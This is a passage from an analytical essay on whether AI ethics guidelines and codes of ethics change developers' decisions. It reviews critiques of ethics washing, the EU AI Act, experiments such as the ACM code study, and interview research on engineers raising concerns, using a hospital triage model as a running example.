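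This is also the part of the comparison that has changed most. In 2019 Mittelstadt thought stronger legal and professional accountability was unlikely in the near term. The EU has since adopted its AI Act and new product liability rules, but these mainly bind companies, and engineers still don't need a licence. Mittelstadt recommends licensing developers of high-risk systems. He also wants ethics to examine businesses as well as individuals, because employers limit what developers can do. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, likewise objects to treating the individual as the place where ethical decisions happen.

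### The charge that guidelines are useless

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and argues that the principles have failed for three reasons.

He calls ethical guidelines meaningless because companies can define the key words to suit products they have already planned. Everyone supports sustainability, for example, and the oil and gas industry uses the word to promote its own use of AI. He calls them isolated because developers learn little ethics at university and then work in an industry that rewards other things. He calls them toothless because breaching them has no consequences. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review whether its projects complied with its AI principles, but the council would have had no power to stop a project.

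Munn concludes that guidelines are also dangerous, because they use up money and expertise that could go to better work. He suggests thinking both more broadly, about who holds power and which groups AI harms, and more narrowly, about matters such as accuracy, audits and standard documents that describe a dataset's origin and limits.

Some of this is convincing, since the provider of the triage model could pick whichever definition of fairness its model already met. Munn's evidence of a bad industry culture is less direct. He cites a survey in which 60 per cent of more than 200 women in Silicon Valley reported unwanted sexual advances. This is a serious finding about how companies treat their staff, but it is weak evidence of how their engineers set thresholds. He also doesn't show that the money spent on guidelines would otherwise have paid for audits.

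His charges that ethical principles are meaningless and that they lack penalties are also in tension. Penalties would help only if a principle already ruled something out, because otherwise nobody could tell when a company had breached it.

Defenders of guidelines accept that many are vague but say that the better ones show how to fix this. No single measure of fairness suits every use, so a guideline can name the general value and require the provider to choose a measure and publish the choice with the reasons for it. The hospital would not need expertise in ethics or machine learning to check whether the provider had done so. It could also compare providers, and reject one that had chosen equal reliability even though this meant missing more women's heart attacks. Some guidelines already contain dozens of such specific requirements, and many recommend the audits, transparency and engagement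 with affected groups that Munn offers as alternatives.

Defenders of ethical guidelines say they were never meant to provide enforcement, which can come from regulators, courts, contracts and technical standards. Under the EU's CE marking scheme, for instance, manufacturers of many products certify their own compliance with legal requirements, and the authorities can act against false claims. The hospital could similarly write a guideline into its purchasing contract, which would oblige the provider to follow it.

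People who defend guidelines in this way concede that a guideline does little by itself, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests. They still disagree about whether a guideline makes later enforcement easier or gives companies a reason to delay it.

### Ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", or publicising ethical principles to look responsible without changing what they do. Hagendorff argues that industry guidelines discourage binding law by suggesting to legislators that self-regulation is enough. He adds that when companies do ask for laws, their requests stay vague. Mittelstadt finds it hard to dismiss the view that many initiatives, particularly industry-sponsored ones, are meant to delay regulation.

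Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, find insufficient support for the charge that political motives lie behind ethical guidelines. They name Hagendorff and Munn among the writers who suspect such motives without a robust method for showing them. They do not conclude that the suspicion is wrong, and they note that companies can benefit from rules that nobody enforces. But a benefit is weak evidence of a motive, since a company that sincerely wanted guidance would get the same benefit.

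The charge is easier to assess as three separate claims. The first is that companies publish guidelines to avoid legislation. Internal emails or testimony could establish that motive, but the wording of a guideline rarely could. The second is that legislators act later or more weakly because guidelines exist. The third is that companies do not do what their guidelines say. This claim does not depend on the first, because a cynical company might still keep its promises to avoid embarrassment, and a sincere one might break them under pressure from a competitor.

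Heymans and Heyman also use the term "ethics bashing" for attacks on ethical principles that serve the attacker's own interests. For example, a company that disliked a guideline on testing could call all guidelines empty to justify following none. Heymans and Heyman also list advantages of non-binding rules, which organisations can adopt across borders and revise quickly. Those advantages matter for a model that changes every week, but a provider can also quickly revise guidelines it finds inconvenient.

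### From the EU's guidelines to its AI Act

Defenders' best evidence comes from Europe. In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, although Munn reports that one of the group's members called them "deliberately vague". Two years later the Commission proposed the AI Act, whose duties on high-risk systems drew on those guidelines. The final Act refers to the seven requirements in its recitals, and several have a recognisable counterpart among its duties.

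| 2019 guidelines | Duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act | What the hospital and provider still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Trained people with authority must oversee the system | How long a nurse needs to question a priority |
| Robustness and safety | The system must be accurate enough for its purpose | How many missed heart attacks are too many |
| Transparency | The provider must supply instructions and build in event logs | What to tell a patient when nobody can explain the output |
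| Fairness | The provider must examine its data for possible bias | Which measure of fairness to use |
| Environmental well-being | Mainly voluntary codes of conduct | Nearly everything |

This history refutes the strongest version of the ethics-washing charge, that guidelines prevent laws, but it does not show that guidelines speed laws up. Europe might have legislated sooner without them, and there is no way to check. The duties for triage systems will apply only from December 2027, more than eight years after the guidelines appeared.

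The guidelines also supplied only part of the law. They helped to determine which topics it would cover, but the EU took many of its enforcement mechanisms, such as conformity assessments and market surveillance, from older product safety laws. The right-hand column shows that the law, like the guidelines, leaves many of the hardest choices open.

Corrêa and colleagues suggest that ethical principles may be turning into law, and cite a rise in recorded AI legislation from one bill in 2016 to 18 in 2021. This rise does not show that guidelines led to laws, because both could have followed from the same public concern about AI. Only 18.7 per cent of the government documents in their sample proposed binding rules.

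### Why a guideline might not reach the engineer

A law can change what a company must do, but most guidelines have to work through the people who read them. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (2024), a scoping review from Imperial College London, starts from the judgement that guidelines for responsible AI currently fail to affect practice. It groups the proposed reasons under five headings, each of which could apply to the triage model:

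- Guidelines are abstract. "Be fair" does not tell an engineer which threshold to set.
- Developers have to select values and reconcile them. Checking for missed heart attacks in small groups of patients requires more of their records, which conflicts with giving patients more control over their data.
- Success is hard to measure. The provider can count false alarms, but it has no obvious unit for respect or dignity.
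- The problem of many hands affects guidelines too. A guideline at the provider does not bind the company that supplied the underlying model or the hospital that installs it.
- Nobody inside the company argues for the guideline or answers for ignoring it. An engineer who delays Friday's update to run more tests may only get a reputation for missing deadlines.

These reasons call for different remedies. More detailed guidelines would help with abstraction, but they would not help an engineer who lacks the authority to follow them, such as one whose manager refuses the extra week. The list does not show which obstacle matters most, and it would be of little use if guidelines affected practice more than the review assumes.

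### Claims that need evidence of conduct

Some of this dispute needs no further evidence. Arithmetic shows that the triage model cannot meet every definition of fairness at once, and no study of developers could tell the hospital which definition to prefer. O’Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, observes that there is no legal demand to be ethical, which anyone can confirm by reading the law. Hagendorff, however, also asks whether guidelines affect people's decisions and answers "No, most often not". That is a claim about behaviour, as are several others in the debate:

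- Developers make the same decisions whether or not they have read a guideline. Researchers can test this by showing one to some developers and not to others.
- Developers know the guidelines but lack the time or authority to follow them. Interviews and surveys can test this, provided that people answer candidly.
- Companies do not do what they have publicly promised. Outsiders can compare the promises with the companies' records, if the promises are specific and the records are public.
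- Guidelines delay laws. This is the hardest to test, because each country has only one history, and researchers would have to reconstruct what legislators would otherwise have done.

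## Experiments on whether codes of ethics change developers' decisions

If a guideline changes what developers do, developers who have read it should decide differently from similar developers who have not. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing who sees it. This spreads experienced and scrupulous people roughly evenly between the two groups, so a large difference between the groups' decisions probably comes from the guideline.

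Hagendorff asks whether guidelines affect decisions and answers "No, most often not", drawing on a 2018 experiment of this kind. Other writers have cited the experiment as evidence that codes of ethics do nothing, but it was too small to show that.

### Eleven dilemmas and the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose. The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

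Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version of it and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short cases, called vignettes, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

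Most of the cases came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum, about matters such as collecting users' data or being honest with customers. The researchers favoured cases that had divided a pilot group, because people do not need a code to make an obvious choice.

One case resembled a dispute between Waymo and Uber over an engineer who had taken self-driving car code home. In it, a developer who wants to keep working can download the data to a personal hard drive and continue at home, or stay late at the office.

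| Group | Take the data home | Unsure | Stay late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the code | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Students who did not | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Professionals who saw the code | 5 | 3 | 41 |
| Professionals who did not | 6 | 3 | 47 |

Among the professionals, 84 per cent of each group chose to stay late. The groups' answers differed more on some other cases, but there was no statistically significant difference on any of the 11, for students or for professionals. Excluding the two students who had neither opened the page with the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company description did not change the results.

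### What the result can rule out

In a university announcement, Murphy-Hill said only that "we were unable to find any effect of the code of ethics" (NC State, 2018). A later summary for programmers in It Will Never Work in Theory (2022) restated this as the premise that a code "does not produce ethical decision-making". That is a much stronger claim, and an experiment of this size cannot support it.

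The experiment had 56 professionals in one group and 49 in the other. If half of them would choose the ethical action without seeing the code, the code would have to move that share by about 27 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For the students, the figure is about 35 points. If the code moved the professionals' share by 10 points, the experiment would miss the effect about five times in six. Researchers would need about 390 developers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

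A 10-point effect would be well worth having, because showing developers a code costs a company almost nothing and ten fewer in every hundred would be willing to do something harmful.

The largest gap among the professionals was in a case about intellectual property. Of those who had seen the code, 71 per cent chose the first of the two actions, compared with 50 per cent of the others. If the code had no effect, a gap this large would appear in a single comparison about one time in forty. Across 11 comparisons, the chance of at least one such gap is about one in four, and the researchers adjusted their tests for this. Among the students, 45 per cent of those who had seen the code chose that action, compared with 47 per cent of those who had not, which is another reason to doubt that the code had an effect. The gap among the professionals may be due to chance, but a larger experiment could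 have settled whether it was.

The result is also harder to interpret because the comparison group had heard that their new employer cared strongly about ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of the code adds to that message. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, by Kaptein and Schwartz, describes a 1979 experiment in which Hegarty and Sims asked 165 business students to decide whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Students who received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention ethics. The two results are compatible if people act more ethically when they learn that their employer cares about ethics, and the details of a code add little.

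McNamara and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Each case offered only two actions, although a real developer might ask the security team for a safe way to work from home. Participants also reported only what they would do, with nothing at stake. The researchers had first tried interviewing people about ethical decisions they had made, but those they approached either could not recall any or seemed uncomfortable discussing them.

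Measuring stated intentions could make a code look less effective than it is, because if nearly everyone says they would do the right thing, the code can't improve their answers much. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño pooled earlier research on unethical decisions at work and were surprised to find that several factors predicted behaviour better than they predicted intentions. They were not studying developers, but their finding is a reason not to assume that a code has no effect on what developers do just because it doesn't change what they say they would do.

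### Students who recognised Dieselgate

Another of the 11 cases resembled the Volkswagen scandal known as Dieselgate. Software in some of the company's diesel cars detected when regulators were testing them and kept pollution within the limits only then. After answering all the cases, participants could say whether any had reminded them of a news story.

None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate had chosen to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the 44 (27 per cent) who did not mention it. McNamara and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013). They suggest that developers might make better decisions if they could see how their choices resemble well-known scandals.

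This is a promising idea, but the evidence for it is weaker than that for the main result because nobody assigned students at random to know the story. Students who follow the news may be more conscientious anyway. The question also came after the decisions, and a student who had just agreed to write cheating software might not have wanted to bring up Volkswagen.

The professionals' answers add to the doubt. Only one of the 105 mentioned the scandal, although most were over 40 and it had already cost Volkswagen about $30 billion. It is hard to believe that none of the others had heard of it. The question may have been better at identifying people who thought hard about the cases than people who knew about the scandal. Forty-two of the professionals (40 per cent) chose to write the software.

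Researchers could test the idea properly by giving the story to a random half of the participants before they decide. Even if the story changed their decisions, it would not remove every obstacle. Some of Volkswagen's own software engineers recognised the problem and objected to their managers but did not report it to the authorities.

### Testing what engineers build

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, examined algorithms that engineers had written rather than their stated intentions. About 400 machine-learning engineers each built a program to predict people's mathematical ability from details on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 people. The researchers had those people's scores on a standardised test, so they could measure each program's errors. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender and compared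 the predictions.

About four-fifths of the engineers were taking an intensive course at a university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

- Some engineers received training data with a realistic flaw: the people in it were not a representative sample.
- Others received data without this flaw.
- A third group received the flawed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
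- The last group received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance.

Better data had the clearest effect in reducing bias. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers' effort, because those with better data worked longer and responded more to the rewards. One explanation is that an extra hour of work improves a program more when the data are good. A company that gives its engineers a statement of values but poor data may therefore get less effort from them as well as worse predictions.

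The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing the scatter in their predictions rather than the bias. Suppose three women should each get an urgency score of 60 from a triage model, but it gives them 40, 50 and 60, which is 10 points too low on average. If an engineer changes the model to give them 49, 50 and 51, its mean squared error falls, but the scores are still 10 points too low on average. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would see an improvement, even though women would still wait too long.

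Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most of those who received it did not follow it, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Those who understood the guide may have been better engineers to begin with, so their success is weaker evidence than the comparison between whole groups. Still, the results complicate the common advice to make guidelines more detailed and practical. A provider that gave its engineers such a guide would have to check that they understood and used it.

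Cowgill and colleagues also tested whether biased programmers write biased programs. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But men's prediction errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging the predictions of programs written by a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of programs written by two men. This is a reason to have mixed teams even if no engineers are more ethical than others.

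The experiment measured real work, but its incentives favoured following ethical advice. Engineers earned rewards for good predictions, and correcting a flawed sample can improve predictions. By contrast, an engineer who delays a triage update to test it on more patients may be going against what the employer rewards. The experiment provides little evidence on whether a reminder would still affect engineers' decisions in such cases.

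A company could also test an ethics framework by asking engineers to use it to revise a design and having outsiders rate both versions. The company would need a second group to revise designs without the framework, because people often improve a design on the second attempt, and someone asked to look again for ethical problems might find them unaided. Without that comparison, higher ratings could be due to the extra time and attention, which a company could provide without any framework.

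### Seventy-nine studies of company codes

Businesses have had written codes of ethics for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have studied business codes far more. Kaptein and Schwartz found 79 studies of whether company codes are effective.

| Finding | Share of the 79 studies |
|---|---|
| Codes were effective | 35% |
| A weak positive relationship | 16% |
| No significant relationship | 33% |
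| Mixed results | 14% |
| Codes were counterproductive | One study |

About half of the studies found at least some benefit. But counting studies is a poor way to decide whether codes work, because it gives a survey of a few dozen people the same weight as one of thousands. It also treats "no significant relationship" as evidence against codes, when a small study may have missed a real effect.

The results depended partly on the research method. In 61 per cent of the studies, researchers asked people for their perceptions of practice, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. In one survey, 91 per cent of managers were satisfied with their own company's code, but this reflects the managers' opinions more than their staff's conduct. Only four studies used more or less objective records of conduct or its results.

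Studies of students were more often negative. Kaptein and Schwartz think this may be because many of them gave students a code and asked for decisions immediately afterwards, which they call a simplistic view of how codes influence attitudes. The objection also applies equally to the professionals and students in the ACM experiment. An employee may come to understand a code over several years, through training, discussions and seeing what happens to colleagues who break it, which is very different from reading it just before a questionnaire.

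Records of conduct are better evidence than opinions, but they also have problems. Mathews compared 485 American manufacturers and found that those with codes faced slightly fewer civil actions from federal regulators, but the difference was not statistically significant. Companies that expect legal trouble have more reason to adopt a code, which could hide a real benefit. At Schiphol airport in the Netherlands, damage to company vehicles fell by 25 per cent within six months of a new code being introduced. Kaptein, one of the researchers there, has also helped more than 40 companies develop codes. There was no similar airport for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the code. Vehicle damage is also easier to count than unfair decisions.

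In another experiment, by Ford and colleagues in 1982, participants imagined that their boss had asked them to sign a false report and destroy the correct figures. Some learned that the company's code protected employees who told the boss's superior the truth. Others learned that the code did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3 per cent. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not very effective, while Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that a manager has more influence than a code. The result fits both interpretations. A written promise of protection seems to have little effect when a manager gives a direct order, but most decisions about a triage model do not involve such an order.

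### Having a code and enforcing it

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had a code of ethics, but its directors waived parts of it so that the chief financial officer could profit from deals involving the company (Schell-Busey, 2009, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*). A study that recorded only whether a company had a code would have grouped Enron with companies that dismissed people for breaking theirs.

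Companies' codes also vary in quality. *Quality matters*, published by Britain's Institute of Business Ethics, reports that a 2023 review found public codes at 189 of the 350 large companies in a London share index. Of those codes, 108 met the institute's standard for a good one. Researchers who compare companies with and without codes therefore group the other 81 with the good ones.

Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, separated a code's existence from what a company does with it. The existence of a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour that people observed at work. The model explained 32 per cent of it once Kaptein added the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and how far senior and local managers made it part of the organisation. This result does not prove that managers' support caused the better conduct, because a well-run company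 may support its code and also hire more careful people.

Meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, are more consistent about enforcement than about codes themselves. Schell-Busey found that codes, their enforcement and top managers' support had positive effects on ethical decisions and behaviour. *The Who, When, and Where of Unethical Choices* reports fewer unethical choices in organisations with "(enforced) codes of conduct", strong ethical cultures and benevolent climates. But *Effective, but not all the time*, an experimental study of how a code's design affects its effectiveness, cites the meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart and colleagues as finding a negative relationship between merely having a code and behaving ethically.

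A negative relationship can arise even if codes don't make people worse, because a company may write a code after a scandal and its staff may still behave badly for years. But codes can also backfire. Kaptein and Schwartz describe a 1994 survey in which a code without other support had a negative effect on how employees saw ethical behaviour at their workplace, while a code backed by training and an ethics office had a positive one. Employees who see managers ignore a code may conclude that it exists to protect the company.

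The evidence for enforcement is also limited. *Good apples in good barrels* notes that the meta-analytic finding rests on a small number of studies, and itself finds that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If that is generally true, penalties most influence the people who need them least. The philosopher John Ladd argued similarly in 1985 that the people who most need a code will ignore it and that good people already know what to do. His argument overlooks people who mean well but do not know what a situation requires, such as an engineer who has never heard that heart attacks in women can have unusual symptoms.

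Some experimental evidence suggests that penalties matter. In 1987, Laczniak and Inderrieden gave students a manager's simulated paperwork and found signs that codes affected their decisions only when sanctions were attached. Schell-Busey recommends that regulators rely mainly on persuasion and keep sanctions for cases where persuasion fails.

Disclosure is a milder form of enforcement. After Enron's collapse, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required public companies to disclose whether they had a code of ethics and whether they had waived it for senior managers. A hospital's contract for a triage model could similarly require the provider to disclose who allowed the release of any update that exceeded the provider's own limit for undetected heart attacks, and why. The hospital could then question that person, which a statement of values alone would not allow.

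### How the results fit together

The experiments seem to contradict one another mainly because they tested different things. The comparison group matters as much as the treatment.

| Experiment | What participants received | What the comparison group received | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | The ACM code | A statement that the company had strong ethical standards | Stated choices | No significant difference |
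| Hegarty and Sims | A president's letter supporting ethics | A president's letter that did not mention ethics | Kickbacks in a simulation | More ethical decisions |
| Ford and colleagues | A code that protected truthful employees | A code that did not cover the case | Stated choices after a boss's order | A 3 per cent difference |
| Cowgill and colleagues | A reminder about bias | No reminder | Errors in programs | Better accuracy, mostly without less bias |

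A code of ethics can help only if it addresses the problem its readers have. In the case about taking data home, most participants already knew which action was safer, so they had little to learn from the ACM code. Engineers with an unrepresentative sample had a technical problem, and a reminder did not tell them how to solve it. The technical guide explained how, but it helped only those who understood it. Ford's participants presumably knew that destroying the correct figures was wrong, and their difficulty was that their boss wanted them to do it.

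The same guideline could therefore help in one company and not in another. A new engineer at the triage provider might learn from it that the model needs separate tests for women. An experienced colleague who has already asked for those tests twice would gain more from the authority to stop Friday's update. A guideline would also have little effect on a manager who sets a target for average waiting times and avoids asking how the model meets it, much like the people who cheated through a machine in the delegation experiments.

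McNamara and colleagues report that a 1996 study by Harrington of people who worked with information systems found that codes had little effect on computer misuse, while people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. This suggests another reason why a code may have little effect, since someone who believes that a harmful outcome is another person's responsibility can agree with the whole code and see no reason to act on it. Naming the person who must approve an update and explain it if it fails addresses that belief more directly than adding another principle would.

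Neither the ACM experiment nor the one by Cowgill and colleagues varied what happened to developers who ignored the advice. These experiments can show the effect of reading a text. Research on businesses suggests that enforcement matters more, but most of that research did not involve software.

A large AI company could test on its own staff whether developers follow a rule more often when someone enforces it. It could give every team the same rule, such as testing each update on 3,000 patients with chest pain, and randomly assign half of the teams a reviewer who blocks any update without a test record. Researchers would compare how often the teams ran the tests and how many emergencies their models missed, and record how often managers overruled the reviewers. The company would have to assign whole teams, because engineers who share an office would soon learn that some colleagues' updates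 were being blocked. It would also need many teams. People who work together tend to behave alike, so a hundred engineers in four teams provide much less information than a hundred who work separately.

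## Interviews and surveys of people who build AI

Experiments can measure the effect of reading a guideline, but researchers have to ask people in the industry to learn what happens to an engineer who follows it and asks to delay an update. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They used grounded theory, building their categories from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis.

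All the participants fitted a pattern the researchers call "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They knew that AI could cause harm and often wanted to prevent it, but the way their organisations worked stopped them. Many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026).

The researchers identified five obstacles, each of which could arise with the triage model:

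- Engineers work far from the people affected. Someone who cleans patient records may never hear about the man in the waiting room.
- Tools and checklists replace judgement. An engineer can run the required bias test without asking whether it covers unusual symptoms.
- Leaders reward speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over the years.
- Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements they have no training to make, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more heart attack.

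Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that more ethics training for engineers will not solve the problem, because its causes are structural. The last obstacle fits this conclusion poorly, since training is one way to prepare people for such judgements. The researchers also propose adding people from other disciplines to the teams, so that an engineer could ask a colleague who knows more about ethics.

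A concern has to go through several steps before it changes a product. Suppose an engineer at the triage provider realises, two days before the planned release of a new version, that the test records include only 40 women with heart attacks. Even if the new version catches all 40, it could still miss up to about 7 per cent of women's heart attacks.

### Noticing the problem

In 2019 it was more plausible that developers did not know the guidelines. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports on interviews at five companies, where developers did not use AI ethics guidelines and were unaware of the academic debate.

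Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, 307 of whom had experience developing AI. Among those 307, the share who were at least "somewhat familiar" with a principle ranged from 76 per cent for democracy and the rule of law to 92 per cent for privacy, and was 88 per cent for accountability. About 68 per cent said they always or often considered ethical principles in their work, and 12 per cent said rarely or never.

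An engineer who has heard of fairness but knows no way to measure it could still report being "somewhat familiar" with it. People also tend to overstate how often they do what they think they should. Baldwin and colleagues did not mention ethics when recruiting participants, to try to limit one source of bias.

The statistical analysis gives some support to the idea that an engineer's position matters. Differences between job roles accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in how well people knew the principles, but about 16 per cent of the variation in how often they considered them. In both cases, most of the variation was between people in the same role.

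Other evidence suggests that training does help. Goldenkoff and Cech, in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, describe a survey of more than 500 working engineers in AI and other fields. Those with formal ethics training were 30 per cent more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action. If both figures are based on all the engineers surveyed, trained engineers who noticed an issue were only about 17 per cent more likely to act on it (1.52 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.17). Training would then have helped mainly with noticing, which is compatible with Vlasceanu and colleagues' account of what happens later. But the training was not randomly assigned, and engineers who chose ethics courses may already have been more alert to ethical issues.

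*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) lists as an open question whether long reliance on coding agents, AI systems that write software, weakens developers' ability to recognise ethical issues. For example, an agent that selects test records might not tell the developer how few of them came from women.

### Deciding whose problem it is

An engineer might notice a shortage of women's records and decide that someone else should fix it. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers about this for their 2023 article on "dislocated accountabilities" in the AI supply chain, the series of people and companies that contribute to a system. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they found that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

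Programmers divide a large software system into modules and specify what each one receives and must produce. A team can then use another team's module without knowing how it works inside, which lets hundreds of people work on one product. This division also gives each team a narrow definition of a job well done.

In the triage case, a contractor might supply old patient records with diagnoses. The provider's modelling team trains the model to match those diagnoses, and another team displays the resulting priorities to nurses. Suppose some of the diagnoses are wrong because doctors missed many of the women's heart attacks. Every team has still met its specification, because the contractor copied the diagnoses accurately, the model matches them, and the screen shows the model's priorities. Someone could find the error by checking whether the women came back to hospital within a month, but no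 specification requires this.

The components' effects are harder to separate than the teams' tasks. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Different combinations of components can produce final models that behave the same way, so nobody can tell from a model's behaviour alone which component caused it. The triage model's low priorities for women might come from the records, from a general medical model that the provider bought and adapted, or from both. Making each engineer accountable for only one component leaves nobody accountable for how the components work together.

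Poor records make the problem worse. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that AI supply chains have few standards for record-keeping, which lets each participant plausibly blame another. This is how the problem of many hands looks to the people involved. A manager in Baldwin and colleagues' survey said the company mainly built what clients asked for and added, "we cannot control the end usage". The triage provider could say the same about a hospital short of nurses, but it does control which patients it tests the model on.

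### Raising it

Even engineers who accept responsibility for a problem may not raise it. One person Vlasceanu and colleagues interviewed considered all the concerns valid but said, "I think none of them get raised."

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42 per cent) and of losing shares in the company (40 per cent). The 82 per cent figure is weak evidence of silence about safety, because the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, and the figure includes anyone who had kept quiet even once.

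Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe the risks in more detail in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One of them, whom they call Dave, had started his former employer's work on AI ethics. He left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a product just before its launch, and he had no protection if he did.

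Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups felt such pressure more. According to Baldwin and colleagues, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) found that people from these groups also report ethical concerns more often. A company that relies on individuals to speak up may therefore place most of the risk on the employees with the least protection.

### Weighing it against the launch

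Even if an engineer speaks up and the provider's ethics specialist agrees that the model needs more tests, the specialist may not be able to require them. Ali and colleagues found that product teams were mostly friendly to such specialists, but recommendations that would delay a launch met with difficulty. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, and the specialists usually had no authority to require a change.

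They had to persuade people instead, so Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs". Dave found out who had the most influence on each team before he presented his results. Another interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach should work for the triage model if more women's records would make it more accurate overall. It is less likely to work when the safer choice costs the company money.

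The company's performance measures also put the specialists at a disadvantage. Managers judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users, while the benefits of an ethical change were hard to count. One interviewee had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to find evidence that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, and he saw no such evidence while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months, because the company kept reorganising. A manager who promised the triage specialist more tests after Friday's release might be in charge of something else by the following month.

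When specialists gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, some engineers sensibly asked what score they had to reach, such as 80 or 85 per cent. Often there was no clear answer. The company's leaders needed to provide one before the work began. If the triage provider had set a maximum rate of missed heart attacks for women, and the number of patients needed to check it, the engineer could point to that rule on Wednesday. Without it, she has only her own judgement to set against a date everyone has agreed on.

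### Acting on it or dropping it

Some concerns did change products. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when they reviewed a product early in its design, when their suggestions could still shape its direction. A provider can easily add women's records while it is still choosing its data, but adding them two days before a release means missing the deadline. The successes seem to have depended on good timing and willing colleagues. None of the successes described involved an employee citing a written guideline to overrule a product manager.

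A guideline may have more effect once someone turns it into a requirement for a particular product. Baldwin and colleagues asked 34 requirements analysts, who write down what a system must do, about this step. Nineteen said they always or often included ethical principles in their documents. Twenty thought ethical requirements improved projects, and ten thought they were a hindrance. These are opinions, but they are evidence that not everyone in the industry regards ethics as an obstacle.

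Companies are less clear about who makes the final decision. Baldwin and colleagues asked 61 managers who was responsible for making sure people followed ethical principles, and let them choose more than one answer.

| Responsible party | Managers who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI development team | 64% |
| Upper management | 64% |
| AI ethics committee | 43% |
| Legal and compliance team | 43% |

Four groups can share this work, but someone still has to decide by the deadline whether to release the system. If a policy makes all four responsible, the engineer still doesn't know who can postpone the release.

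Of 107 developers who answered the question, 64.5 per cent said their company assessed ethical risks and impacts. But in describing these assessments, one mentioned the security team's regular checks and another wrote only "Peer reviews". Neither would necessarily reveal that the triage tests included too few women.

Outside auditors also have trouble getting companies to act. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure does not show what proportion of recommendations companies ignored, because it includes any auditor who had even one rejected.

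The kind of staff Ali and colleagues studied may also have become rarer. Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, estimates that the share of "responsible tech" jobs focused on ethics fell from 58 per cent in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025, while technical jobs focused on compliance grew rapidly. Compliance officers can cite a law instead of relying on persuasion, as ethics specialists had to. But if the law requires only a completed form, they may produce what Vlasceanu and colleagues call "compliance theatre", in which a company displays its commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it.

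The studies cover different steps, with the least evidence about the last one.

| Step | Who documents it | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Vlasceanu and colleagues, Baldwin and colleagues, Goldenkoff and Cech | Most developers report knowing the principles, and trained engineers notice more |
| Deciding whose problem it is | Widder and Nafus | People answer for their own component |
| Raising | Vlasceanu and colleagues, Ali and colleagues, Mousicos | Speaking up can carry a professional risk |
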